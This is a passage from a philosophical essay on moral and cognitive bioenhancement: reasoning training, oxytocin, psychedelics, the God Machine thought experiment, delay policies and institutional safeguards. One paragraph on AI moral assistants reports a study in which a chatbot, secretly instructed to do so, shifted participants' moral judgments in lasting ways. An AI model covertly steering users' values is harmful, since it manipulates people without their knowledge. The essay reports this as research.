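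Indirect enhancement doesn't fully protect individuality either, because the designer decides which ways of thinking to encourage, and people in some religious traditions reject some of them. Schaefer thinks the danger is much smaller than with direct enhancement because people may use their improved reasoning to reach values the designer strongly dislikes. A designer who would cancel the program for that reason was not neutral to begin with.

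### The six capacities

In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu name six capacities they would improve to make people morally reliable, which means likely to reach correct moral conclusions. They have in mind judges, jurors and members of ethics committees as well as the general public. They revised a list from a 1951 paper by the American philosopher John Rawls, who identified competent moral judges by their abilities rather than their opinions.

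*Logical competence* helps people notice when their views conflict. Someone may believe that all corrupt politicians deserve punishment, even for mild corruption, that her favorite politician is mildly corrupt, and that he doesn't deserve punishment. At least one of these beliefs must be false. Finding a contradiction reveals an error whatever the correct moral views are, provided they are consistent with one another.

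*Conceptual understanding* means knowing what a moral idea covers and how much weight it should have. A doctor who believes that killing is wrong needs to know whether switching off a ventilator counts as killing.

*Empirical competence* is skill with ordinary facts. Before jurors can decide whether a senator deserves punishment for taking bribes, they have to judge whether he took any and whether the witness is trustworthy. Schaefer and Savulescu include long-term memory and broad general knowledge in this competence.

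*Openness* is the willingness to change one's mind after reasoning well. People who discover a contradiction in their views can leave it unresolved out of pride or attachment, and then they gain nothing from the discovery. Openness is partly a motive, but it is a motive to revise beliefs rather than to act on them.

*Empathetic understanding* is the ability to imagine what someone else is going through. People who have little idea how bad torture is will misjudge whether it could ever be justified to prevent terrorism. Rawls wrote of "sympathetic knowledge", but Schaefer and Savulescu avoid the word "sympathy" because it usually implies a desire to relieve suffering, and they don't want to build that moral view into the list.

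*Bias avoidance* means keeping irrelevant factors, such as self-interest or the wording of a question, out of one's moral judgments.

Focus, planning and willpower are not among the six capacities. Schaefer and Savulescu left out treatment for weakness of will because their account concerns judgments, though they think such treatment might be a useful supplement. These omissions make the proposal safer than a drug that lets anyone concentrate for twelve hours a day. But the pension fraudster could still use most of them. Logic would help him keep his story consistent, a good memory and a knowledge of finance would help him answer investors' questions, and understanding how a lonely widower felt would help him win the man's trust. Only openness and freedom from moral bias seem of little use to him.

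### Garbage in, garbage out

Schaefer and Savulescu consider an objection to their proposal that resembles the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out." People reason from moral premises and intuitions, and the six capacities don't guarantee that these are sound. Better reasoning from a cruel premise may lead to a crueler conclusion, as it might have done for Huckleberry Finn.

They reply that the other capacities can correct errors that logic alone would make worse. Many people who defended slavery relied on false claims about black people's nature, which empirical competence could expose. Empathetic understanding would make it harder to overlook what slaves suffered, and openness would make it easier to question what one's neighbors believed. This is a good answer when a bad premise depends on a factual mistake or a failure of imagination. It is also a reason to teach the six capacities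 together, because teaching logic alone would be riskier.

Schaefer and Savulescu's other reply concerns consistency. Someone who holds two contradictory moral views must be wrong about at least one of them. If she notices and gives one up, she may keep the right one. Even if she is equally likely to keep the wrong one, she no longer holds two views that cannot both be true. Greater consistency would therefore make people less reliable only if they systematically gave up the correct view. Schaefer and Savulescu see no good reason to expect this, especially since bias avoidance is one of the six capacities.

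That argument is plausible for judgments, but people's conduct can get worse without any systematic error. Suppose 100 prison guards believe both that prisoners deserve whatever pain they suffer and that nobody should ignore a person in pain. When a prisoner asks for medicine, they act on the second view and fetch it 70% of the time. A logic course then makes them notice the conflict, and each guard gives up one view and always acts on the other. If each is equally likely to keep either view, about 50 will always fetch the medicine and about 50 never will, so the share of requests they grant falls from 70% to about 50%.

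More generally, let h be the share of occasions on which inconsistent people act well, and r the share of those people who resolve the inconsistency correctly. If they then always act on the view they keep, consistency improves their conduct only if r is greater than h. If the guards had been kind only 30% of the time, the same course would have helped the prisoners. The course does harm when people already act well more often than they would if they chose between their principles by coin toss.

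When a whole community shares a bad premise, systematic error is also more likely than Schaefer and Savulescu suggest. A guard who hears every day that prisoners deserve to suffer will know the arguments for that view well, and may know few arguments for mercy. Training in bias avoidance would help him only if it led him to see the harsh view as a bias.

### The thoroughgoing racist

To train people to avoid bias, someone has to decide which factors are irrelevant. Schaefer and Savulescu suggest two ways to do this. The program's designers can declare that race, for example, is irrelevant to most moral judgments. Schaefer and Savulescu consider this a mild assumption, because people who ignore race can still disagree about almost everything else. Alternatively, the designers can rely on each person's own standards and count people as biased only if they are influenced by something they themselves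 consider irrelevant. This second kind of program would help an employer who rejects racism but unintentionally favors white applicants.

Getting people to follow their own standards wouldn't help a thoroughgoing racist who believes that white people are morally superior, because he already follows his standards when he favors white people. Schaefer and Savulescu accept this, but they say that such people are fairly rare today, and that he might still improve if he knew more about the facts and understood race, fairness and equality better.

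Evidence may change a racist's mind if his racism rests on a false belief, as the landlord's prejudice against immigrants did. But if he starts from the belief that white people are superior, he may have no factual mistake to correct. He can understand equality perfectly well and still think it applies only among white people. He can also vividly imagine what his victims feel and still believe they deserve it.

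Better logic might even make a racist worse. Suppose he likes his black accountant and treats him well. If he learns to reason more consistently, he may notice that this exception conflicts with his principles and fire the man. Himmler wanted Germans to give up exceptions of this kind.

The case also weakens the reply to the "garbage in, garbage out" objection. Schaefer and Savulescu expect bias avoidance to help remove the racism behind a morality that accepts slavery. But many slaveholders sincerely thought that race mattered, so a program based on their own standards would have left that belief unchanged. To correct it, the designers would have had to insist, rightly, that race was irrelevant, and so impose a moral view that much of the society rejected. Committed racists may be rare now, but they were common in the places where people most needed to improve.

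### Better judgment without better conduct

Even a perfectly reliable judge of right and wrong may not care about doing right. Schaefer and Savulescu say the six capacities would make people better philosophers, but they don't think philosophers' training makes them better people than anyone else. Not caring about doing right matters less in jurors and members of ethics committees, whose job is mostly to make sound judgments. The pension fraudster might reach a fair and thoughtful verdict as a juror in someone else's fraud trial while still defrauding his own investors.

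It would also be hard to tell whether the program had worked. Schaefer concedes that its disadvantage is a "lack of full verifiability". If the designers judged its success by whether people's views or conduct had improved, they would have to rely on their own moral opinions, and he thinks the enhancement would then become direct. He would let them measure only whether the capacities had improved.

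But higher scores on a logic test don't show that anyone has become more moral. Doctors can use a patient's cholesterol level to judge whether a drug is working because other researchers have checked cholesterol levels against heart attacks. Under Schaefer's rule, nobody running the program could check test scores against behavior in the same way. The trials in Chicago and Liberia would have broken the rule, since the researchers judged those programs by arrests, thefts and violence.

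The rule is stricter than Schaefer needs, because his distinction depends on what the designers are trying to do. They could teach reasoning for its own merits and still stop the course if its graduates began to commit twice as many assaults. That decision would rely on the moral view that assault is bad, but very few people would feel that the designers had imposed that view on them.

### The dilemma of neutrality

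Anyone who hopes to improve people without dictating their values faces a dilemma. Enhancing capacities such as memory or concentration, without considering what people will use them for, will amplify whatever aims they already have. But choosing capacities because they favor good outcomes requires deciding which outcomes are good, so the chooser's own values shape the program.

Schaefer tries to avoid both problems by choosing ways of thinking that lead toward the truth, whatever it turns out to be. Medical researchers similarly trust a well-run trial before they know whether the drug works. But they can later see whether patients recover, and they have learned from such results which kinds of trial to trust. People can't check moral conclusions this way without assuming that some are correct. Schaefer makes the same point against direct enhancement when he argues that we can't verify an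 enhancer's moral intuitions without making further moral assumptions, but it applies equally to his own claim that good reasoning leads to good morals.

The six capacities also reflect a moral view. Schaefer and Savulescu include empathetic understanding because they think other people's experiences matter in deciding what is right. A strict theocrat might replace it with knowledge of scripture. Still, a program that teaches people to check the facts, be consistent and imagine how others feel imposes much less than one that makes everybody generous, though it also gives us less reason to expect generosity.

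Philosophers who propose AI assistants for moral reasoning face the same dilemma. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose a program that questions users instead of giving them answers, and Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, wants it to remain neutral about values. Other designers would have the assistant apply the user's own principles. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, warn that such an assistant could become an echo chamber, and that anyone who restricts which principles it accepts is taking a moral stance. Early tests of AI in moral discussion show both benefits and risks. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), members of discussion groups with a supportive AI teammate scored 0.86 on average for backing up or qualifying their claims, compared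 with 0.76 in groups without AI. A contrarian AI made no difference. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 people, in which Socratic dialogue with an AI made some people with extreme political positions more moderate, though not necessarily more correct. They considered other perspectives more but didn't argue better, and the effects after a month were mixed. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, show how easily a chatbot can be used for direct enhancement or for corruption. They asked 53 people to discuss examples of wrongdoing with a chatbot secretly instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient. On average, their judgments moved in the intended direction and were still different two weeks later, although people found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

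### Values that every reasonable view accepts

DeGrazia accepts that enhancers need moral values but would let the state use only those that any reasonable moral view includes. Specker and colleagues report his argument that every program of moral enhancement must specify what counts as an improvement. He points out that schools and the criminal law already rely on shared values. Schools teach children to be civil, for example, and the law punishes theft but not a failure to give to charity. According to an encyclopedia entry by Forsberg and Douglas, his suggested targets include sadism, prejudice against outsiders, defective empathy, impulsiveness, weakness of will and an inability to face unpleasant facts. Adults choosing for themselves, and parents choosing for their children, could also follow their own reasonable values.

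This proposal deals more easily with the thoroughgoing racist, because the designers can treat his racism as a defect whether or not he agrees. They can also check their results by counting assaults. But they have to decide who is reasonable. DeGrazia includes socialists, libertarians and moral conservatives, excludes neo-Nazis, and admits that it is very hard to define "reasonable" without assuming what one wants to prove. Respectable citizens of a slaveholding town might well have called abolitionists unreasonable, so the method is most trustworthy in a society that has already corrected its worst mistakes.

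Schaefer objects that people agree on the names of virtues but not on what they require. Almost everyone favors justice and altruism, but an enhancer would have to decide what justice is and how much altruism morality demands. DeGrazia partly avoids this objection by focusing on defects. People who disagree about fair taxes can agree that it is bad to enjoy another person's pain. Some defects are harder to agree on. DeGrazia counts unwillingness to compromise as a defect only when refusing leaves everyone worse off. Without that condition, an abolitionist who refused to compromise over slavery would need treatment. But people will often disagree about whether the condition applies.

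Forsberg and Douglas think it is unclear whether either DeGrazia's approach or the procedural one can produce agreement on anything beyond the worst moral failures. They expect much less agreement about animals, future generations and the changes that might be needed to prevent a climate disaster. Schaefer and Savulescu add that people probably have the most room to improve on controversial questions. The worst failures are still a sensible place to start for anyone worried about amplification, because a treatment that reduced sadism or murderous hatred would also reduce the number of people willing to use a terrible weapon.

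A more serious difficulty is that a person's defects can protect other people. DeGrazia's list includes weakness of will and an inability to find creative solutions to difficult problems. Reasonable people may agree that both are defects, but curing them would help the fraudster. Even impulsiveness can protect a victim, if it makes an enemy lose his temper when he might have planned a careful revenge. So the designers should also ask whether removing a defect would do good in someone whose other traits are bad. Removing sadism or racial hatred usually would, but curing weakness of will or impulsiveness often would not.

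Treatments that change what people want qualify most easily under DeGrazia's proposal, so it protects best against amplification where it goes beyond improving capacities to change motives. It can do this without imposing a detailed morality, for example by reducing sadism, which very few people endorse on reflection. But Harris doubts that anyone planning mass murder would volunteer for treatment. Forsberg and Douglas report Persson and Savulescu's reply that treating only part of the population could still reduce great harms to which many people each contribute a little, such as climate change.

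## Delay, conditions and restraints outside the person

Most of the abilities that help a charity organizer also help a fraudster, so choosing carefully which capacities to enhance reduces the danger of amplification without removing it. A society could respond by delaying enhancement, by offering it only to people who also agree to have their motives improved, or by using external restraints to block harmful acts. Some of these measures would close the gap between people's abilities and their disposition to use them well. Others would leave the fraudster as willing to hurt people as before, but with fewer chances to do so.

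### Waiting until people are better

The simplest policy is to hold back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready. Fenton objects that a biological moral enhancement would require much new science, which cognitive enhancement would probably speed up. A pause would therefore delay moral enhancement as well as the dangers of cognitive enhancement. She adds that Persson and Savulescu think a malicious minority already threatens us without enhancement. If they are right, waiting is also dangerous, and the urgency is a reason to speed up science.

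Whether to delay cognitive enhancement depends on how much it would shorten the search for an effective moral enhancement and how much it would raise the risk of catastrophe in the meantime. Suppose that without it the search would take 60 years, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. The risk over the whole wait would be about 11%. If cognitive enhancement doubled the yearly risk but shortened the wait to 25 years, the total would fall to just under 10%. If it shortened the wait only to 40 years, the total would rise to about 15%. Roughly, going ahead is safer if it shortens the wait by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. Fenton's objection therefore shows that delay isn't automatically the cautious choice, but it doesn't prove that we should hurry, because nobody knows either number.

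Fenton also thinks we could lose our best chance against climate change by delaying. Enhanced scientists might find ways to reverse the effects of carbon, and enhanced economists might be better at selling alternative energy to "brighter politicians". She says we will almost certainly not find a solution without enhancement. That is too strong, because part of the difficulty is getting people to make sacrifices they already know are necessary, and cleverness may not help much with that.

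Harris emphasizes the deaths that occur while we wait. He borrows an argument from the historian Barrington Moore, who thought it hypocritical to dwell on the victims of the French revolutionary terror and forget the people whom the old order had killed year after year. Harris argues that anyone who counts the deaths enhancement might cause should likewise count the deaths it might prevent. He expects ordinary benefits, such as more alert pilots, long-distance drivers and emergency medical staff, as well as defenses, including antidotes to engineered diseases and ways to divert asteroids. He adds that the wait would be longer than it sounds, because researchers would have to perfect moral enhancement, everyone would have to receive it, and we would then need more time to learn whether it had worked.

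Harris accepts that caution is right if haste would kill more people than delay, but he doesn't estimate either death toll. Suppose enhancement would save a million lives a year, so a 30-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths. In a world of eight billion people, raising the risk of extinction over those 30 years by less than 0.4 percentage points would cause as many expected deaths, even without counting anyone born later. The daily deaths from delay are therefore a serious reason to proceed, but not a decisive one for someone who believes that enhancement would add several percentage points to that risk.

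Harris's point about incompetence is harder for supporters of delay to answer. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that a global village will have "global village idiots", and that just one of them could cause a disaster. Harris mentions the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which nobody intended. Better attention might have helped an operator who misread a gauge, but kindness wouldn't have. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is dangerous, but reply that they called moral enhancement necessary, not sufficient, for removing the danger. They could add that carelessness depends partly on motive, since a technician who cared more about the neighbors might check the valve twice. Intelligence helps prevent accidents, but it also allows people to build more complicated reactors that can fail in new ways.

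Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever asked for a halt, and want some of the research that cognitive enhancement speeds up to go toward improving people's motives. But they admit that finding and applying the techniques may take too long. Until the techniques are ready, cognitive enhancement would proceed without the moral enhancement that they think should accompany it. Delaying cognitive enhancement would keep it from widening the gap between capacity and motive, but wouldn't close the gap, because people would still have today's weapons and motives.

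### Gordon and Ragonese's two stages

Gordon and Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, call this predicament a "spinning wheel of delays". They want a policy that takes the danger of catastrophe seriously, recognizes the cost of slowing cognitive progress, and doesn't hold up moral enhancement unnecessarily. Their proposal has two stages, which work out in practice as follows:

1. As better cognitive enhancers appear, regulators make them available only to researchers who are trying to develop safe and effective moral enhancement.
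2. Psychologists screen these researchers beforehand. They look for signs of a wish to do terrible harm, not for ordinary moral flaws.
3. The enhanced researchers work on drugs, brain–computer interfaces and other methods. The second stage begins only if they succeed.
4. Everyone can then have the moral enhancement. The state encourages people to take it but forces nobody.
5. People who have voluntarily taken it may have cognitive enhancement as well.

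One objection is that a researcher may be malicious. Gordon and Ragonese answer that people who want to destroy humanity are so rare that a small group is very unlikely to include one. If one person in a million wanted this, there would be about 8,000 worldwide, but a random group of 500 researchers would have only a 0.05% chance of including any. But the group wouldn't be random. Someone who wanted a better mind for terrible purposes would have a strong reason to apply, and psychologists would have to catch him while he tried to seem harmless.

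The enhancers might also leak to the public. Gordon and Ragonese accept this risk because they think it is smaller than the risk of having no moral enhancement at all. A brain implant, which requires a surgeon, would be easier to control than a pill. Healthy people already get hold of Ritalin and modafinil, and they would probably get hold of a more effective drug too.

Gordon and Ragonese also consider the objection that discoveries, such as the detection of gravitational waves, come from teams rather than lone geniuses. They reply sensibly that better memory and focus would help team members do their own tasks and check one another's work. They are less convincing about inequality. Bostrom and Roache feared that a cognitively enhanced elite might gain great power, and Gordon and Ragonese answer that the first stage would enhance only a minority. But that minority would itself be an elite,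 although a few hundred researchers working on moral enhancement are unlikely to gain that much power.

More importantly, they concede that many of the deaths that worry Harris would continue during the first stage, because a cancer researcher would get no enhancement. If nobody ever developed an effective moral enhancement, that stage would never end.

The second stage could close the gap for people who took both treatments. Suppose the pension fraudster accepts the moral treatment in order to get the planning treatment. If the moral treatment works on him, he loses interest in the fraud. If it doesn't, he becomes a better planner and also gets official proof that he is trustworthy, which he can show to the pensioners. The condition therefore protects people only as well as the moral treatment works on its worst recipients. A good average result could hide harm done by a minority, like the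 psychopathic men at Oak Ridge.

### What could improve motives by 2026

Savulescu and Persson reviewed the early candidates in 2012, in an article that Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. The best known is oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding. In one experiment, players who had inhaled it entrusted much more money to a partner, who could keep the money or return some of it. In another, people who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when that person was of another race than when the person was of their own. The victim's race made no significant difference in the placebo group.

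Citalopram, an antidepressant that raises the brain's available serotonin, led people to divide money more fairly. But people became more likely to reject unfair offers when researchers lowered their serotonin, which suggests that raising it might make people easier to exploit. Generosity in a laboratory game is also very different from giving up a plan for mass murder. *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* (Andersson, 2014) quotes a passage in which Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that nobody has found a biomedical method with sufficiently precise effects, and that perhaps nobody ever will.

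More recently, interest has turned to psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for the first systematic review of the arguments. Some philosophers favor these drugs because they doubt that raising or lowering a single trait will make anyone better overall. Someone with more empathy may feel too sorry for an abuser to report him, and someone with less aggression may fail to defend a stranger from an attacker. Supporters hope that psychedelics, with suitable guidance, will loosen rigid habits of thought and help people respond better in many situations. But the drugs may make people more suggestible, so an unscrupulous therapist or a charismatic leader could give them worse values.

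Streicher and colleagues also mention methylphenidate (Ritalin), which might count as a moral enhancer for someone whose poor impulse control leads him to harm people. It could help a violent man who hates his temper, but it would only make a fraudster more productive. Chatbots can also shift people's moral judgments, but in either direction. Several methods can therefore influence moral feelings and opinions, but none reliably gives a dangerous person good motives.

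### Compulsion and herd immunity

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because those who most need it are the least likely to want it. Gibson writes in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) that they defended this view in 2013 but have since moved away from it.

The philosopher Vojin Rakić objects that compulsion would rob everyone of a freedom essential to being human, and would therefore be a form of Ultimate Harm. This stretches the term, since people on a compulsory drug might still have friends, work and lives worth living. Persson and Savulescu reply that nobody has unlimited free will anyway, and that some limits are good for us, such as our aversion to hurting others. But that doesn't give a government permission to add new limits. Compulsion also has a practical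 problem, since a state that could find every would-be mass murderer and make him take a drug could presumably arrest him instead.

Gibson suggests that a voluntary program might be enough because bad behavior can spread from person to person, like a disease. Once enough people are immune to a disease, vaccination protects even the unvaccinated, which epidemiologists call herd immunity. In the simplest model, if each case would lead to R new ones when no one is immune, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population is above 1 − 1/R. If every official who took bribes led three others to start, bribery would decline once more than two-thirds of officials were immune to temptation, even if the rest had refused treatment.

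This idea is promising against bribery, gang violence and other conduct that people pick up from those around them, but less so against an attack planned by a loner. Refusers may also live and work together, as members of a militia do, and then a high rate of immunity in the rest of the country would do little to stop bad ideas from spreading among them. Gibson assumes throughout that an effective enhancement exists and that people agree about what is good, and asks only how many people would need the treatment.

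### When better cooperation makes things worse

Even an effective treatment might have dangerous results. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, argues that our basic moral traits are fragile, meaning that the results of changing them are likely to differ more from what we reasonably expected than the results of changing memory or physical strength.

His main example is cooperation. Persson and Savulescu want more of it because nations must work together on problems such as climate change and nuclear weapons. But Fabiano cites evidence that groups whose members cooperate well with one another tend to cooperate least with outsiders. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis modeled Stone Age human evolution and found that cooperation could have evolved only together with hostility toward other groups. A drug that made citizens more helpful to one another might therefore make their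 countries more likely to fight. Reducing loyalty to one's own group might not help either, because people who ignore group membership are more often selfish individualists than people who care about all humanity.

The evidence is worrying but not conclusive. Even if two traits tend to occur together, strengthening one may not strengthen the other. In one oxytocin experiment that Savulescu and Persson describe, people given the hormone cooperated less with outsiders when doing so benefited their own group, but they did not become hostile toward them.

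Fabiano also fears that a change in values could be impossible to undo. He imagines Steve, who hates violence but is sometimes tempted to use it against injustice. Steve takes a pill to become less aggressive. He then finds violence even more repugnant, so he takes another pill, and then another. Eventually he cares so much about avoiding violence that he would rather humanity died out. Even if he stops after one pill, he may no longer feel outraged by world poverty. He would once have wanted to reverse this change, but now he doesn't, because outrage seems to him too much like violence.

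A drug that wore off would be safer than Fabiano's story suggests. If Steve ran out of pills for a week, his old values would return, and he could judge what the pills had done to him. Genetic changes would give him no such opportunity. The danger would be greatest if a whole society changed at once, because nobody with the old values would remain to object.

Allen Buchanan, whom Fabiano discusses, thinks human beings are sturdier than this. Evolution has given bodies backup systems and separate parts, so one small change rarely makes the whole body fail. Fabiano replies that evolution protected us against dangers our ancestors often met, and that nobody has ever encountered a drug that changes basic moral motives. Persson and Savulescu can't easily agree with Buchanan, because their own argument about the house of cards seems to apply to moral psychology too. They could answer that researchers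 would plan and test their changes, but trials on individuals might not reveal an effect that appears only between groups.

Fabiano concludes that moral enhancement is risky but not that we should give it up, and he hopes that a careful balance of virtues would reduce the risks. Pairing capacities with better motives is still the only one of these policies that aims to close the gap completely. However, it requires a treatment that nobody has, and a faulty version could make people more capable and morally worse.

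### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson imagine a restraint that leaves people's capacities and general values alone, in a 2012 article in *The Monist* and again in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016). A computer called the God Machine monitors every human mind. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape, the computer changes his mind or makes him forget the plan. This takes nanoseconds, and he never notices. The machine doesn't interfere with petty theft, because Savulescu and Persson think interference with freedom is bad in itself and only preventing a greater evil can justify it. They use the machine to ask whether people who find it repellent have a good reason, and they don't expect anyone to build it.

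Harris's reason comes from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris thinks people deserve credit for resisting evil only because they could have chosen it, so someone who can't choose evil isn't good, however well they behave.

Persson and Savulescu answer with an example based on Harry Frankfurt's work. Suppose you decide to do the right thing for good reasons. Unknown to you, a mechanism in your brain would have forced that decision if you had been about to decide otherwise, but it never had to act. You seem to deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, although you couldn't have chosen wrongly. Harris compares this to being in a room that you don't know is locked, and says you aren't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but say you stay freely if you stay because you want to.

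Savulescu and Persson are right about most people. A woman who has never thought of murdering anyone would think and act the same way with or without the God Machine. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, points out that the case changes if people know about the machine, as they would in the society Savulescu and Persson describe. Someone who knows that she can't commit murder may deserve no praise for refraining from it, but we give people very little praise for that now. Most of what we admire, such as patience with a difficult parent or honesty about money, would still be up to her.

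Harris (2016) insists in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing for reasons not to do wrong, and the God Machine takes that choice away from the would-be murderer. Persson and Savulescu accept in *Enharrisment* (2016) that the machine undermines freedom, and they say it isn't moral enhancement as they understand it. Harris thinks this is a retreat, because their original aim was to "ensure" that nobody chose to cause a catastrophe, and the machine would do that.

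The value of this freedom remains in dispute. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, notes that Harris's side has to explain why the freedom to fall matters more than the good of people behaving morally. Harris says he wouldn't want to sacrifice freedom for survival. That is admirable when said of one's own life, but here other people would be harmed. Persson and Savulescu quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes parents torturing their small daughter and asks why anyone should learn about good and evil if it takes such suffering. Murder also takes away every freedom the victim had, while preventing it would take away only the killer's freedom to kill.

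The objection from freedom is even weaker against some real treatments. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2013) accepts that a drug that planted a powerful desire to give to charity might restrict a person's freedom. But he contrasts it with a drug that reduced her emotional biases, or her temptation to act against her own sincere judgment. The violent man who wants to walk away from provocations would be freer after this second kind of treatment.

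As a safeguard against amplification, the God Machine would stop a terrorist from releasing a virus, however clever he had become. But he would still hate his victims and might plan the same attack again, so the gap between his abilities and his motives would remain. The machine also wouldn't prevent harm that accumulates from many small acts. It wouldn't slow climate change, for example, because no single car journey is a grave wrong. The pension fraudster might also be able to keep stealing, and a cleverer one would learn to keep each theft just small enough that the machine wouldn't intervene.

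### Who would control the restraint

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, thinks the debate about freedom has concentrated too much on choices and too little on power. He borrows the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. A machine that can stop a murder could likewise stop a vote or a friendship. Sparrow concludes that it would take away people's freedom altogether, even if it never acted on them.

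That conclusion goes too far if the machine can do nothing except prevent murder, torture and rape. Pettit's slave is unfree because his master can treat him as he likes, and a machine with fixed limits doesn't have that power. But whoever sets the limits might.

Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine and decide borderline cases. But some acts, including the killing and torture of innocent people who don't consent, would stay permanently on a black list, and others would stay permanently on a white list. If members of the assembly were about to change either list, the machine would change their minds. Persson and Savulescu think this limit on democracy is justified because voters can make terrible mistakes, citing Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

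This would protect people from a later tyrant but not from the machine's original designers. In Huck Finn's Missouri, the designers might well have put helping a slave escape on the black list. Huck would then have paddled ashore and told the slave hunters about Jim, and no later assembly could have corrected the list. The law against helping slaves escape was bad, but people could break it. Persson and Savulescu compare the machine to the laws we accept under a social contract, though they admit it goes further because it removes the ability to disobey. That ability is very valuable when the law is unjust, even if it is worth little when the law forbids torture.

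Sparrow's concern applies to real drugs as well. A government that could reliably alter people's motives could make them docile, which would probably be easier than making them act for the right reasons. He thinks we would need strong democratic institutions and well-educated citizens before we could trust any government with such a technology, and he questions whether we would still need moral enhancement if we had them.

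### Institutions, and the people who don't volunteer

Sparrow would rather change the conditions in which people act. He blames war, terrorism and climate change largely on economic and political inequality, and he thinks removing rewards for selfish and short-sighted behavior would do more good than any drug. He points out that some societies have avoided or managed such problems for long periods without altering anybody's brain. This is good evidence that human nature doesn't make these problems inevitable. It is less reassuring about weapons that a few people could use, because a fairer society would still contain some people who wanted to kill.

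Institutions can also restrain those people directly, often without knowing who they are. Suppose a laboratory stores a dangerous virus in a freezer that two employees must open together. If one employee in 10,000 is willing to steal the virus, and the two are chosen independently, the chance that both are willing is one in 100 million. The rule works whether the employees are kind or cruel, provided they don't recruit each other. Making them cleverer might weaken the rule, because a clever thief may trick his colleague.

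Andersson argues that morally deficient people can't be trusted to run a program of moral enhancement, because their defects would shape its rules. If that objection were decisive, it would also count against schools and courts. Schaefer, commenting on Andersson's article, suggests that people may judge well most of the time and still fail catastrophically now and then, so they can use their good judgment to guard against those failures. For example, a sensible person might set a rule in the morning about how much she may drink that evening. This works less well when everyone shares the same mistake, as in a slaveholding town.

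A government could instead limit who receives an enhancement. It might allow a powerful drug only for surgeons on night shifts, or only for people without convictions for violence. Such limits would exclude some obviously dangerous people, but not an embezzler with a clean record. They also would not stop a stranger from turning a conscientious biologist's discovery into a weapon.

Voluntary moral enhancement avoids the worst dangers of state control but probably fails to reach many of the people who matter most. A violent man who hates his temper would volunteer, but a fraudster wouldn't, nor would a terrorist who thinks his cause is just. In the earlier example, 1,000 would-be attackers produced a yearly risk of about 63%. If a voluntary program changed the minds of 90% of ordinary citizens but only 10% of the attackers, the risk would fall to about 59%. The tenfold improvement in security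 considered earlier would reduce it to about 10% without changing anyone's mind.

Incentives might lead more people to take moral enhancement treatments. A reader of Andersson's article imagines hospitals, banks and police forces starting to prefer morally enhanced applicants. People who think they are already good enough would take the treatment to get a job, and refusing it would gradually become suspicious. Another reader replies that some governments would reward the ideology they favor, and that employers may prefer loyalty to morality. A bank, for example, might pay for a treatment that made its staff too loyal to report fraud.

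Institutions mostly limit damage, though living under fair ones may also improve people's motives over time. Their great advantage is that they can work now, even on people who would refuse every treatment. If pension funds had to keep their money with an independent bank, the fraudster would have to deceive the bank as well as the pensioners. Enhancement would make him better at deceiving them, but enhanced auditors at the bank would also be more likely to catch him.
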